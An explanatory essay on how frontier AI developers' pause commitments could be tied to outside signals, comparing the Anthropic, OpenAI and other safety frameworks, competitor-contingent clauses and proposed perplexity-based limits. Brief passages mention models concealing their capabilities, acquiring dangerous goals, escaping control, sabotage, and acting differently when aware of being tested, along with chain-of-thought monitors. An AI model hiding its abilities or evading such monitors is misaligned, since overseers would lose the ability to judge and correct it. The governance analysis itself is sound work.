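# Tying an AI developer's pause decisions to signals from outside the company

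## What does it mean to tie a pause to a signal from outside the company?

A pause commitment is an AI developer's promise to temporarily stop work on a model if continuing would be too dangerous. Leading developers have published such promises since 2023. Under most of them, the company's own staff test a model for dangerous abilities, and its executives decide what to do about the results. A developer could also tie a pause to an outside signal, meaning relevant information that does not come from its own evaluations. Such a signal might be a rival's new model, an accident, or a government warning.

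### Frameworks, thresholds and the if-then form

The companies in question are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. California's SB 53, a 2025 state law, uses computing power as a stand-in for capability. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law covers a company once it starts training a model with more than 10^26 computational operations, and the company counts as a "large" frontier developer if its yearly revenue also exceeds $500 million.

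In a safety framework, an AI developer publishes which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework. The first framework appeared in September 2023. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one. Twelve companies had done so by the time METR, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluations, compared the frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

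Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two for biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and "Critical" if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. The difference matters for pausing because OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model, but requires them during development too for a Critical one, whether or not it plans to release anything.

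The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and it delays release or further development until it does. In the essay's main example, X is the ability to advise an amateur well enough to give him a substantial chance of producing a weapon of mass destruction. Y requires that determined users reliably fail to get that advice out of the model and that terrorists are highly unlikely to be able to steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not even store the model. Since no test shows exactly when a model gains the capability, the essay also recommends a buffer, so that the developer acts when the capability seems near.

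### What stops, and the six parts of a condition

"Pause" can mean at least three things. A developer can withhold a model from the public, though it may keep training the model and using it in-house. It can also stop its own staff from using the model, which is a serious step where models do much of the engineering. Or it can halt a training run, which keeps that model from becoming more capable but leaves every existing model in service.

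A company that promises one kind of pause has not necessarily promised another. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Amazon, Naver and xAI had only deployment conditions, while Magic and NVIDIA had only development conditions. Actual pauses can also cover some activities and not others. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company stopped one kind of training for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold for longer, and suspended some internal uses of its models.

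A pause condition is a rule, set in advance, under which a developer stops a specified activity if a specified signal appears and does not resume it until a specified test is met. A complete condition has six parts. The two examples below are invented.

| Part | What it settles | Condition on the developer's own tests | Condition on an outside signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | What the developer watches for | A model's success in hacking exercises | An attack on hospital computers in which someone used an AI model of any make |
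| Source | Whose word counts | The developer's evaluation team | The national cybersecurity agency |
| Threshold | How much is enough | Success in half of the hardest exercises | Loss of emergency care at one hospital for a day |
| Action | What stops | Release of the model | Release and internal use of models with similar skill |
| Duration | How long the stop lasts, at least or at most | No limit | At least two weeks |
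| Resumption rule | What must be true before work restarts | New safeguards withstand outside testers | The developer shows that its safeguards would have blocked the attack |

If a developer leaves one of these blank, it will have to fill it in later, probably in a hurry and with money at stake. A condition needs both a duration and a resumption rule, though the two are easily confused. With only a time limit, work can restart when nobody has fixed anything, and with only a resumption test, work can be held up indefinitely if the test proves impossible to pass.

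### Four kinds of outside signal

The "if" in an if-then commitment doesn't have to be about the developer's own model. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, discussed a proposal for a blueprint that would match policy responses to conditions in society, including "specific demonstrated harms" as well as model capabilities. That proposal concerned governments, but a company could write its own conditions the same way.

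The hospital attack in the table is an incident, an event in the world that reveals a danger. A second kind of signal is what rivals' models can do. If a competitor releases a model that breaks into well-defended networks unaided, a developer training a model of similar size might halt its run until it has tested for the same skill. A third kind is an official judgment from a government. For example, a national AI institute might warn developers that current methods for stopping jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) have failed, and a developer might suspend its next release until the institute has checked a fix. A fourth kind is the judgment of an expert panel. Five scientists with no financial tie to the company might read its unpublished test results, and if a majority found the safety argument inadequate, training would stop until they voted again.

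These signals differ in how much interpretation they need. A panel votes on what should happen with the developer's own model. A rival's release is only indirect evidence about that model, since two models of the same size can differ a good deal in what they can do and how well their makers have guarded them.

### Signals that excuse

In all of those cases the signal starts a pause, but a signal can also excuse a developer from a pause it would otherwise owe. Carnegie Endowment suggests that early voluntary commitments may contain an "escape clause" that lets a developer stop complying if someone who isn't complying is close to building more capable models. Some developers have versions of this. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Some of Anthropic's promises to delay also depend on where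 its competitors stand.

Such clauses are based on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. The argument is that if another company already sells dangerous help, withholding one more source of it protects few people. The weakness, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, is that when one company lowers its standards, the baseline the others measure themselves against drops too. Each reduction can then look harmless to the company making it.

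So the same event, a rival's release of a model with strong hacking skills, could require one developer to pause and allow another to continue. The harm from a mistake also depends on whether the signal is meant to start pauses or excuse them. If a false alarm starts a pause, the developer loses time and perhaps customers. If a pause is wrongly excused, say because a developer overrates a rival's unreleased model, the public loses a protection it was told it had. That seems a good reason to ask for stronger evidence before excusing a developer from a pause than before starting one.

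### Why a company's own tests may not be enough

One objection to relying on internal evaluations is that the company judges its own case. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on what the company does next. The board and a separate trust must also approve if a marginal-risk argument plays a major role, and outside experts must review certain reports. Still, the people who decide on a pause are mostly the people who would have to explain its cost. Seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero for involving internal auditors.

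The tests are also fallible. The Carnegie Endowment notes that a model that seems to lack an ability may show it when someone words the request differently, trains it a little further or gives it better tools. A model can also look more capable than it is because it has memorised similar problems. Stelling and colleagues add that a model might conceal what it can do. When Anthropic dropped a fixed safety buffer from its policy in October 2024, it conceded that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. Better tests have not eliminated the problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal use of a model after staff saw behaviour that its existing evaluations had not captured.

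Even a perfect and honest test of one company's model would not cover other companies' models. Anthropic now puts this point at the centre of its policy. It argues that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on several developers, and that if a careful one stopped while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic has an interest in this argument, which relieved it of an expensive promise, and it grants that the situation had not yet arisen. But it is hard to dispute that the risk depends on several developers. It is less clear what follows, since a developer that learns of dangerous models elsewhere could take that as a reason to stop or to carry on.

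There is also a strong case for relying on internal tests, because they come earlier. Staff can run them while a model is still in training, before anyone outside the company has used it, whereas an incident comes only after something has gone wrong. Waiting for an incident is tolerable when the harm is a bug, but not when it is a pandemic. OpenAI based its August 2026 pause partly on its own preliminary evidence about an unreleased model.

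Developers also have far better access to the model than anyone else. They can test a version that hasn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests, or train it specially for a dangerous task, to find the most an attacker could get from it. Outsiders can usually test only the finished product with its safeguards on. A developer that dropped its own tests and relied on outside signals would probably get later and cruder warnings. Outside signals make more sense as an addition to internal tests, for cases in which those tests find no danger but other evidence suggests they should have.

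### How firm the existing promises were

An outside signal would be attached to the commitments a company has already made. At Seoul, the companies agreed that, in the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Stelling and colleagues, all at SaferAI, assessed how the twelve published frameworks, as they stood at the end of 2025, put this into practice. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as nuclear power and aviation, on a scale from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary). One researcher scored most of the criteria, a second scored those on governance, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency. Firm wording ("we will") earned more than discretionary wording ("we may consider"). Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

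For full marks on one criterion, a developer must commit to pausing development or deployment whenever it cannot show that its safeguards are adequate. It must also explain how it would pause before the risk became unacceptable and how it would withdraw a model already in use. Another criterion is whether the developer monitors changes in risk outside its own models, such as the growing use of AI in successful cyberattacks.

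| Developer | Promise to halt | Watching outside risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 0% |
| Meta | 50% | 25% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% |
| G42 | 25% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 10% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% |
| Magic | 25% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 50% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% |
| Cohere | 0% | 10% |

A score of 50% means that a framework covers the point moderately well but leaves important gaps. It is not an estimate of how likely the company is to pause. The gaps differ by company. OpenAI committed to halting development at its Critical thresholds but had no provision for withdrawing a released model. Anthropic would pause the training of more capable models, but its language about models already deployed was softer. Meta promised to stop only where a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the promise would not apply if a rival's model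 were equally dangerous. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system. Its score seems generous given METR's finding that its framework had no condition for halting development, but this may be because the criterion accepts a pause in deployment.

The scores are based on companies' documents, and a company might be stricter or laxer in private. The scoring also involves judgment, and the benchmark is deliberately ambitious for such a young industry. Still, the wording now matters legally, because SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a large developer's own framework, and a company can hardly violate a statement of what it "may" do.

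One of the four best scores, Anthropic's 50%, is also out of date. It is for the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which still included the public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that, from the first version, the company had promised to pause if those safeguards were not ready in time. The February 2026 rewrite removed the promise to pause regardless of what others did, though Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing.

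A pause condition tied to an outside signal needs both elements in the table, a firm promise to stop and regular monitoring of the outside world. Only Meta scored at least 25% on both. Google DeepMind scored highest on monitoring but among the lowest on the promise to stop. Part of its monitoring score was for taking into account its own progress in speeding up AI research, which is not a signal from outside the company.

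## How do rivals' models already affect what developers promise?

Several developers refer to rivals in their safety frameworks, Anthropic probably in the most detail. An appendix to its Responsible Scaling Policy lists what the company calls competitor-contingent commitments, which apply only if rivals meet a stated condition, such as being far behind or equally careful. Other developers mostly mention rivals to explain when they might loosen their own commitments.

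### Anthropic's three scenarios

The appendix in version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, describes three scenarios. Two of them cover only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its capability threshold for automated research and development (R&D). Anthropic's models cross it if they can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast as it would be without much help from AI, with automation a plausible cause and further acceleration likely. "Twice as fast" means two years of progress in one, so if the normal yearly gain is ninefold (three times the computing power, used three times as efficiently), a year at the doubled rate brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

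The scenario called "Anthropic in the lead" begins when the company has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon follow. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and must delay development and deployment until it can. This would be hard, because Anthropic would have to show, among other things, that neither its own staff, including the chief executive, nor even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal the model to make a catastrophe significantly more likely, and that the model had not picked up dangerous goals in training. The duty to delay also ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

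In the case "Competitors have strong safety measures", Anthropic has no such lead, but it has "strong evidence" that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make that kind of argument. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can judge it, and delay development and deployment until it does.

Anthropic's "general upleveling" commitment applies when even one competitor has one better safeguard, such as a filter that blocks far more requests for help with weapons than Anthropic's and costs no more to run. Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to do as well, but says it will not necessarily delay anything, so the commitment is not a pause condition. The commitment has no stated end point and, unlike the other two, can apply to any model, whatever the state of the race.

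The two commitments that can require a delay fit into a table.

| | Rivals are careful | At least one rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic has a clear lead** | Delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone | The same, since rivals this far behind do not affect the duty |
| **One or more rivals are close or ahead** | Delay until it matches those rivals' overall risk reduction | No commitment to delay |

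### The case with no commitment

Anthropic had the bottom right cell in mind when it argued that the least careful developers would set the pace. One careless rival is enough to put the company in that cell. Suppose five competitors are about to build highly capable models and four can make strong safety arguments. Because the fifth cannot, Anthropic does not have to match the other four before it goes ahead.

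A rival with poor safeguards can also end a delay that has already begun. If Anthropic is holding back a model because it has a clear lead and the rival catches up, Anthropic's duty to delay lapses and nothing replaces it. Ending a delay also requires less proof than starting one. Anthropic needs clear evidence of a lead before it owes a delay, but the delay can end once it no longer believes the lead is significant.

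Developers may usually lack good information about rivals' models, which are hard to measure from outside. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies, and says it will use its best judgment. Read literally, though, both commitments to delay require good evidence about rivals before they bind. Anthropic is therefore free to continue when it lacks that evidence, so a rival's secrecy has the same effect as its carelessness. This seems the wrong default if skipping a needed pause does more harm than pausing unnecessarily. Anthropic's choice is understandable, however, because a duty to pause whenever it was unsure about its rivals would be nearly as strict as the promise it had just given up.

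Some of Anthropic's commitments don't depend on what its rivals do. It says it will keep its existing protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons. At the automated R&D threshold, it also plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and sabotage. GovAI calls these unconditional commitments "relatively modest". Anthropic has further duties if it thinks the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own share of that risk is small. Its published risk report must then compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what it did to press for regulation.

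Anthropic may also pause when no commitment applies. In April 2026, after readers found the wording unclear, it amended the policy to say that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought appropriate. It has since used that freedom. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had put off pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes a six-week delay to release. It also quotes Amodei on two other holds, one on the general release of new frontier models until the company improved its filters against misuse, and one on the full internal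 use of a model.

Amodei attributed these holds to the state of Anthropic's own safeguards, so they show that a developer can pause without a written condition that requires it. But outsiders could not have predicted the holds from the appendix, and they have little basis for judging when the holds should end. Amodei said the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", which leaves Anthropic to set the standard and decide whether it has been met.

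Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, although he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also argues that a leading company has the most influence over how others behave but speeds up the field by being ahead, a tension that bears on the lead scenario. On that view, a lead is worth having and worth using to slow down, and the appendix lets Anthropic stop using it this way once the lead is nearly gone.

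### Has Anthropic reached the threshold?

This may soon matter in practice. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. In the version filed on 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had determined that it met the automated R&D threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

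METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared non-public data, found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the line by mid-July, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low. According to Zinner, METR calculated from figures in the private version of the report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the line.

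It is unclear how this affects the appendix, which applies to highly capable models, because Anthropic's determination was about its pace as a company. But the lead scenario covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", and a company that expects its future models to double the rate of progress must be fairly close to developing one. If so, whether Anthropic has to delay depends on its rivals. It would have to delay until it could show that catastrophic risk was contained if there was clear evidence that nobody else was near, but not if one careless rival was close behind. In the November filing, Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

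### How the promise to pause became conditional

Anthropic's original 2023 promise allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in response to rivals only in an "extreme emergency", according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). The company's example was a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, where AI could itself help in the defence. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments.

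In October 2024 Anthropic made the exception much broader. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without "equivalent" safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that this would add only a small amount of risk, and said it would also press the US government to regulate. The clause was in a footnote, while the first page of the document still called the policy a "public commitment".

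Under the old policy, as GovAI explains, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. Since the February 2026 rewrite, it starts with weaker safeguards and must strengthen them if rivals are careful or far behind. When a close rival is plainly careless, the two versions have much the same effect, because Anthropic could get out of its promise under either. They differ most when nobody knows what the rival is doing. The old policy would have kept the promise to pause in force until Anthropic could justify an exception, whereas the new one doesn't require a delay while evidence about rivals is lacking.

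Anthropic (2026) explained the change partly by problems with its own thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but evidence this uncertain persuaded few people. It also doubted that any company could meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described the highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

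Executives put more weight on the competition. In Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist and Responsible Scaling Officer, says the company had hoped its unilateral promises might lead to legislation or a treaty, but that this "hasn't materialized as of yet". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

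Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a blog post. GovAI reports that he thinks sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely" and that he emphasized how much work even the existing safeguards had taken. GovAI also reports a less familiar part of the company's case, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to deceive itself. If declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger a pause, the people making that judgment had a strong motive to find that it hadn't. A company that can admit to a dangerous capability without having to pause may describe the danger more honestly.

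The main complaint, about trust, was that Anthropic had made its old promise look more binding than it was. GovAI largely agrees, saying the company gave people that impression and did not correct it. Karnofsky describes what Anthropic gave up as "implied unilateral commitments", and others replied that the commitment had been stronger than that. The word "implied" is hard to defend because the first page of the policy said "public commitment". Karnofsky has a stronger case if the point is that the promise had been conditional since 2024, but readers had to reach a footnote to learn that.

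GovAI also regrets losing the costly and credible signal that Anthropic would have sent by pausing under a public promise, which would have shown that it took the danger seriously. People will pay less attention if the company publishes a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then releases the model anyway. Even so, GovAI came to prefer the new policy, partly because Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguards and partly because GovAI had never thought a pause very likely. It compares three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly. It argues that the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to understate the risk it was adding.

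That argument seems right about honesty, but Anthropic had options besides keeping the old promise and making none. It could have kept the duty to pause, with an exception that required it to publish evidence of a rival's carelessness before going ahead. The holds of November 2026 are also slight evidence against the idea that no developer can realistically slow down alone. But they are short, and Anthropic chose when to begin them, so we can infer little from them about whether it would have kept an open-ended promise.

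### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

OpenAI's clause on rivals resembles the one that Anthropic dropped. OpenAI's first framework had no such clause, but the company added a section on marginal risk in April 2025, as Williams and colleagues recount. Under that section, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer's model reaches High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would otherwise have to hold a model back until the original safeguards were ready, so a lower requirement can shorten a pause or remove the need for one.

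Three conditions apply to the reduction. It must not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and the company must publicly acknowledge that it has made the change.

The acknowledgement is the easiest part for outsiders to check. It may also do the most to discourage casual use of the clause, because a company that lowers its safeguards has to say so publicly, where journalists and regulators can see it. The promise to stay more protective than the rival is weak if the rival has almost no safeguards, because OpenAI could then drop most of its own and still keep the promise. OpenAI also says it would share information to support its claim to be more protective, but part of that comparison concerns a model it did not make.

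The rest of the clause depends on the proviso about overall risk. According to Williams and colleagues, OpenAI has to establish that the other model has the capability, that its safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing OpenAI's own safeguards would add little to the total risk. The last condition can fail even if OpenAI has perfect information about the rival. Some harms grow with the number of people who use a model. If a small company's chatbot gives dangerous health advice and a company with far more users relaxes its own protections to match, many more people will get bad advice. Models can also be more dangerous together than apart, since a person can use one for the part of a task that the other does badly. The clause works best for harms that one determined user could cause with one capable model, when that user already has access to such a model.

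Williams and colleagues point out that this would look odd in aviation, where a company could hardly ask to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They allow that biology offers a better precedent, since one more laboratory working with a virus adds comparatively little risk when several already do. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, so a laboratory does not decide alone whether the extra risk is acceptable.

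### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

At least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks in October 2025 referred in some way to marginal risk relative to competitors, according to Williams and colleagues. Google DeepMind's wording had changed the most. In February 2025 it wrote that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones, which could have excused almost anything. It deleted that sentence in September. The remaining wording was narrower and mostly about security. The company might adjust its protection against theft if a model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. This is easier to defend than most such clauses, because a thief gains little by stealing a model if similar ones are already easy to get.

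Meta built the comparison with rivals' models into its threshold, since its "critical" level covered only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Microsoft measured how much capability a model added beyond available tools, including models whose weights anyone can download. Amazon asked whether a model gave "material" help beyond existing research and tools, which might include other companies' models.

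The stage at which a company compares its model with rivals' matters in practice. OpenAI must first accept that its model is dangerous and then announce that it is lowering its safeguards because of a rival. A company that builds rivals into its threshold can conclude that its model never crossed it, so it has no exception to announce. Microsoft's and Amazon's wording is vague enough that rivals' models may play only a small part in their decisions. Meta's wording is much less vague, though Williams and colleagues could not tell how the company would apply it.

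### A rival's lead as a reason to stop

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. The charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing it might become a race with no time for safety precautions. The company left the details to case-by-case agreements but suggested a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

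Under this stop-and-assist clause, a rival's success is the signal to stop. That makes sense if the aim is for someone to build AGI safely and it matters less who does. Today's frameworks assume instead that a careful developer must stay near the front to do any good. When a careful rival is close, Anthropic promises to be equally careful and carry on, whereas OpenAI's charter would have had it stop competing once the rival was close enough to AGI. The charter would probably have been harder to apply, because OpenAI would have had to decide that a competitor was both "value-aligned" and likely to succeed, and then persuade its staff and investors to help that competitor.

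The clauses compare as follows. Those of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are as they stood in October 2025.

| Clause | What must be true of rivals | Effect on the developer's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, clear lead (2026) | None will soon have a highly capable model | Tightens: show that risk is contained, or delay |
| Anthropic, careful rivals (2026) | All close rivals have strong safety measures | Tightens: match them, or delay |
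| Anthropic, better safeguard (2026) | One has a better safeguard at similar or lower cost | Tightens slightly: make an effort, without a duty to delay |
| Anthropic's former exception (2024) | One has passed or will soon pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Loosens |
| OpenAI, marginal risk (2025) | One has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Loosens, under three provisos |
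| Google DeepMind | Public models are about as capable and less secure | Loosens security requirements |
| Meta | Another model would enable the same catastrophe | Loosens: the threshold is not reached |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Available models or tools already give similar help | May loosen, by the same route |
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | A careful project is close to AGI | Tightens: stop competing and assist |

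Anthropic's present clauses are stricter than the rest of its current policy but looser than its 2023 promise, because a delay it once promised regardless of what its rivals did now depends on them. The clauses that tighten its duties apply only when rivals are either careful or far behind. None of these developers has promised to stop if a careless rival builds something dangerous, although that is the outside signal most likely to mean that the danger has grown.

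## Can a developer know how capable its rivals' models are?

A clause that refers to rivals is only as reliable as the developer's information about them. Williams and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), say that any such comparison requires the three judgments in OpenAI's clause: whether the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, whether its safeguards are weaker, and whether matching those weaker safeguards would add meaningfully to the total risk. The companies do not explain in their frameworks how they would make any of these judgments.

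### How each judgment can go wrong

A company can overrate a rival's model. Companies find even their own models hard to rate. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it put stricter protections in place while still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. To judge a rival's model, a company may have to rely on press releases and research papers, which can contain exaggerated claims and often describe tests unlike the company's own.

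It can also underrate the rival's safeguards. Companies keep some of them secret for competitive or security reasons, and chatting with the model doesn't reveal them all. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, the refusal may come from its training or from a separate filter, and two different methods may protect equally well. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure even their own safeguards.

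The effect on total risk depends partly on what criminals know. A terrorist may not realize that a little-known model would help him, or may find it too hard to run. If a company then loosens the restrictions on its famous chatbot to match, he gets help he would not otherwise have found. The problem is worse for loss of control. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%, and escaped models might also help each other.

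Williams and colleagues worry about errors that wrongly excuse a company from its safeguards, and they note that competitive pressure makes such errors more likely. But a company that must pause when a rival crosses a threshold has a reason to decide that the rival hasn't. The same executives could therefore rate the same model high if that would excuse them from safeguards, or low if a high rating would start a pause.

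A company could avoid the problem by comparing its model with a fixed baseline, such as the models on sale in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, says a fixed baseline is clear and consistent but could hold a company back while others proceed with weaker safeguards, whereas a baseline that moves with the market allows "risk creep". A fixed baseline also doesn't help a developer that wants to stop when a rival builds something dangerous.

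### What outsiders can see

Anyone can buy access to a released model and test it, though usually with its safeguards on. A rival can learn much more from an open-weight model, which anyone can download, because it can train away the model's refusals and test the capabilities they hid. Companies also publish system cards, which report a new model's test results and safeguards, but they choose what to include.

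Public benchmarks offer a more neutral comparison. The research group Epoch AI combines many of them into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with a plausible range from 151.5 to 158.4. On Anthropic's version of the index, the gap between two successive OpenAI models, o1 and o3, is about as wide as that range.

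Such scores can also show when a company speeds up. Epoch AI found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist broke this trend down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page begun in 2024. OpenAI accelerated in 2024, while Anthropic did so only in late 2025, by a similar factor. Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI help with its research, but nostalgebraist suspects it came from a training method that OpenAI had scaled up earlier. It is hard to tell from public scores which explanation is right, and the answer would matter a great deal for a pause condition about automated research.

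Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones vary too. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. In October, Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The two estimates cover different skills, and Moonshot released its model a week after Epoch AI's estimate came out. Still, a developer that had promised to act once open models came within four months of closed ones would have to decide which gap it meant.

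### What outsiders cannot see

Both estimates leave out models that companies have built but not released. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published a chart that included three such models, dated August, September and November. According to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. A rival could have tested every Claude model on sale and still underestimated how capable Anthropic's best model was.

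Computing power is not a reliable guide to capability either. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 training operations (the threshold in California's SB 53), often far fewer, although some of them had advanced the frontier. Outsiders had tended to overestimate the computing power used.

### Pretraining loss and perplexity

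Labs could instead publish a measure of how well their unreleased models learn. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers test it on held-out text, which they have kept out of the training data. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the developer records the probability of the one that actually came next.

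Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the rest of the calculation. The developer takes the negative natural logarithm of each recorded probability and averages the results. That average is the loss, also called log-perplexity. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

Raschka's sample sentence is "I really like chocolate". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts from "I" and gives "really" a probability of 0.5, then "like" 0.25 and "chocolate" 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so the loss, their average, is about 0.77 and the perplexity is about 2.2. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 2.2 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave "like" a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.54 and a perplexity of 1.7.

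Loss also measures compression. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that a computer can use a model's predictions to compress text without losing any of it, and that the better the predictions, the fewer bits it needs. To predict well, a model has to pick up regularities in the text, which is why some researchers treat loss as a rough measure of general ability.

### Pachocki's common limits

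Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes that view in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). His essay of 22 November proposed loss as a measure for comparing developers and setting shared safety standards. He also published OpenAI's own figures. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At a loss of about 0.76, a model began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

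Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. The typical probability (geometric mean) that OpenAI's models assigned to the correct token rose from 37% with GPT-3.5 to 47% at a loss of 0.76. A loss of 0.68 to 0.7 corresponds to about 50%.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes at length Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Another limit and another milestone would then follow. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki expects current ways of checking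 models to get worse as models become more aware of being tested.

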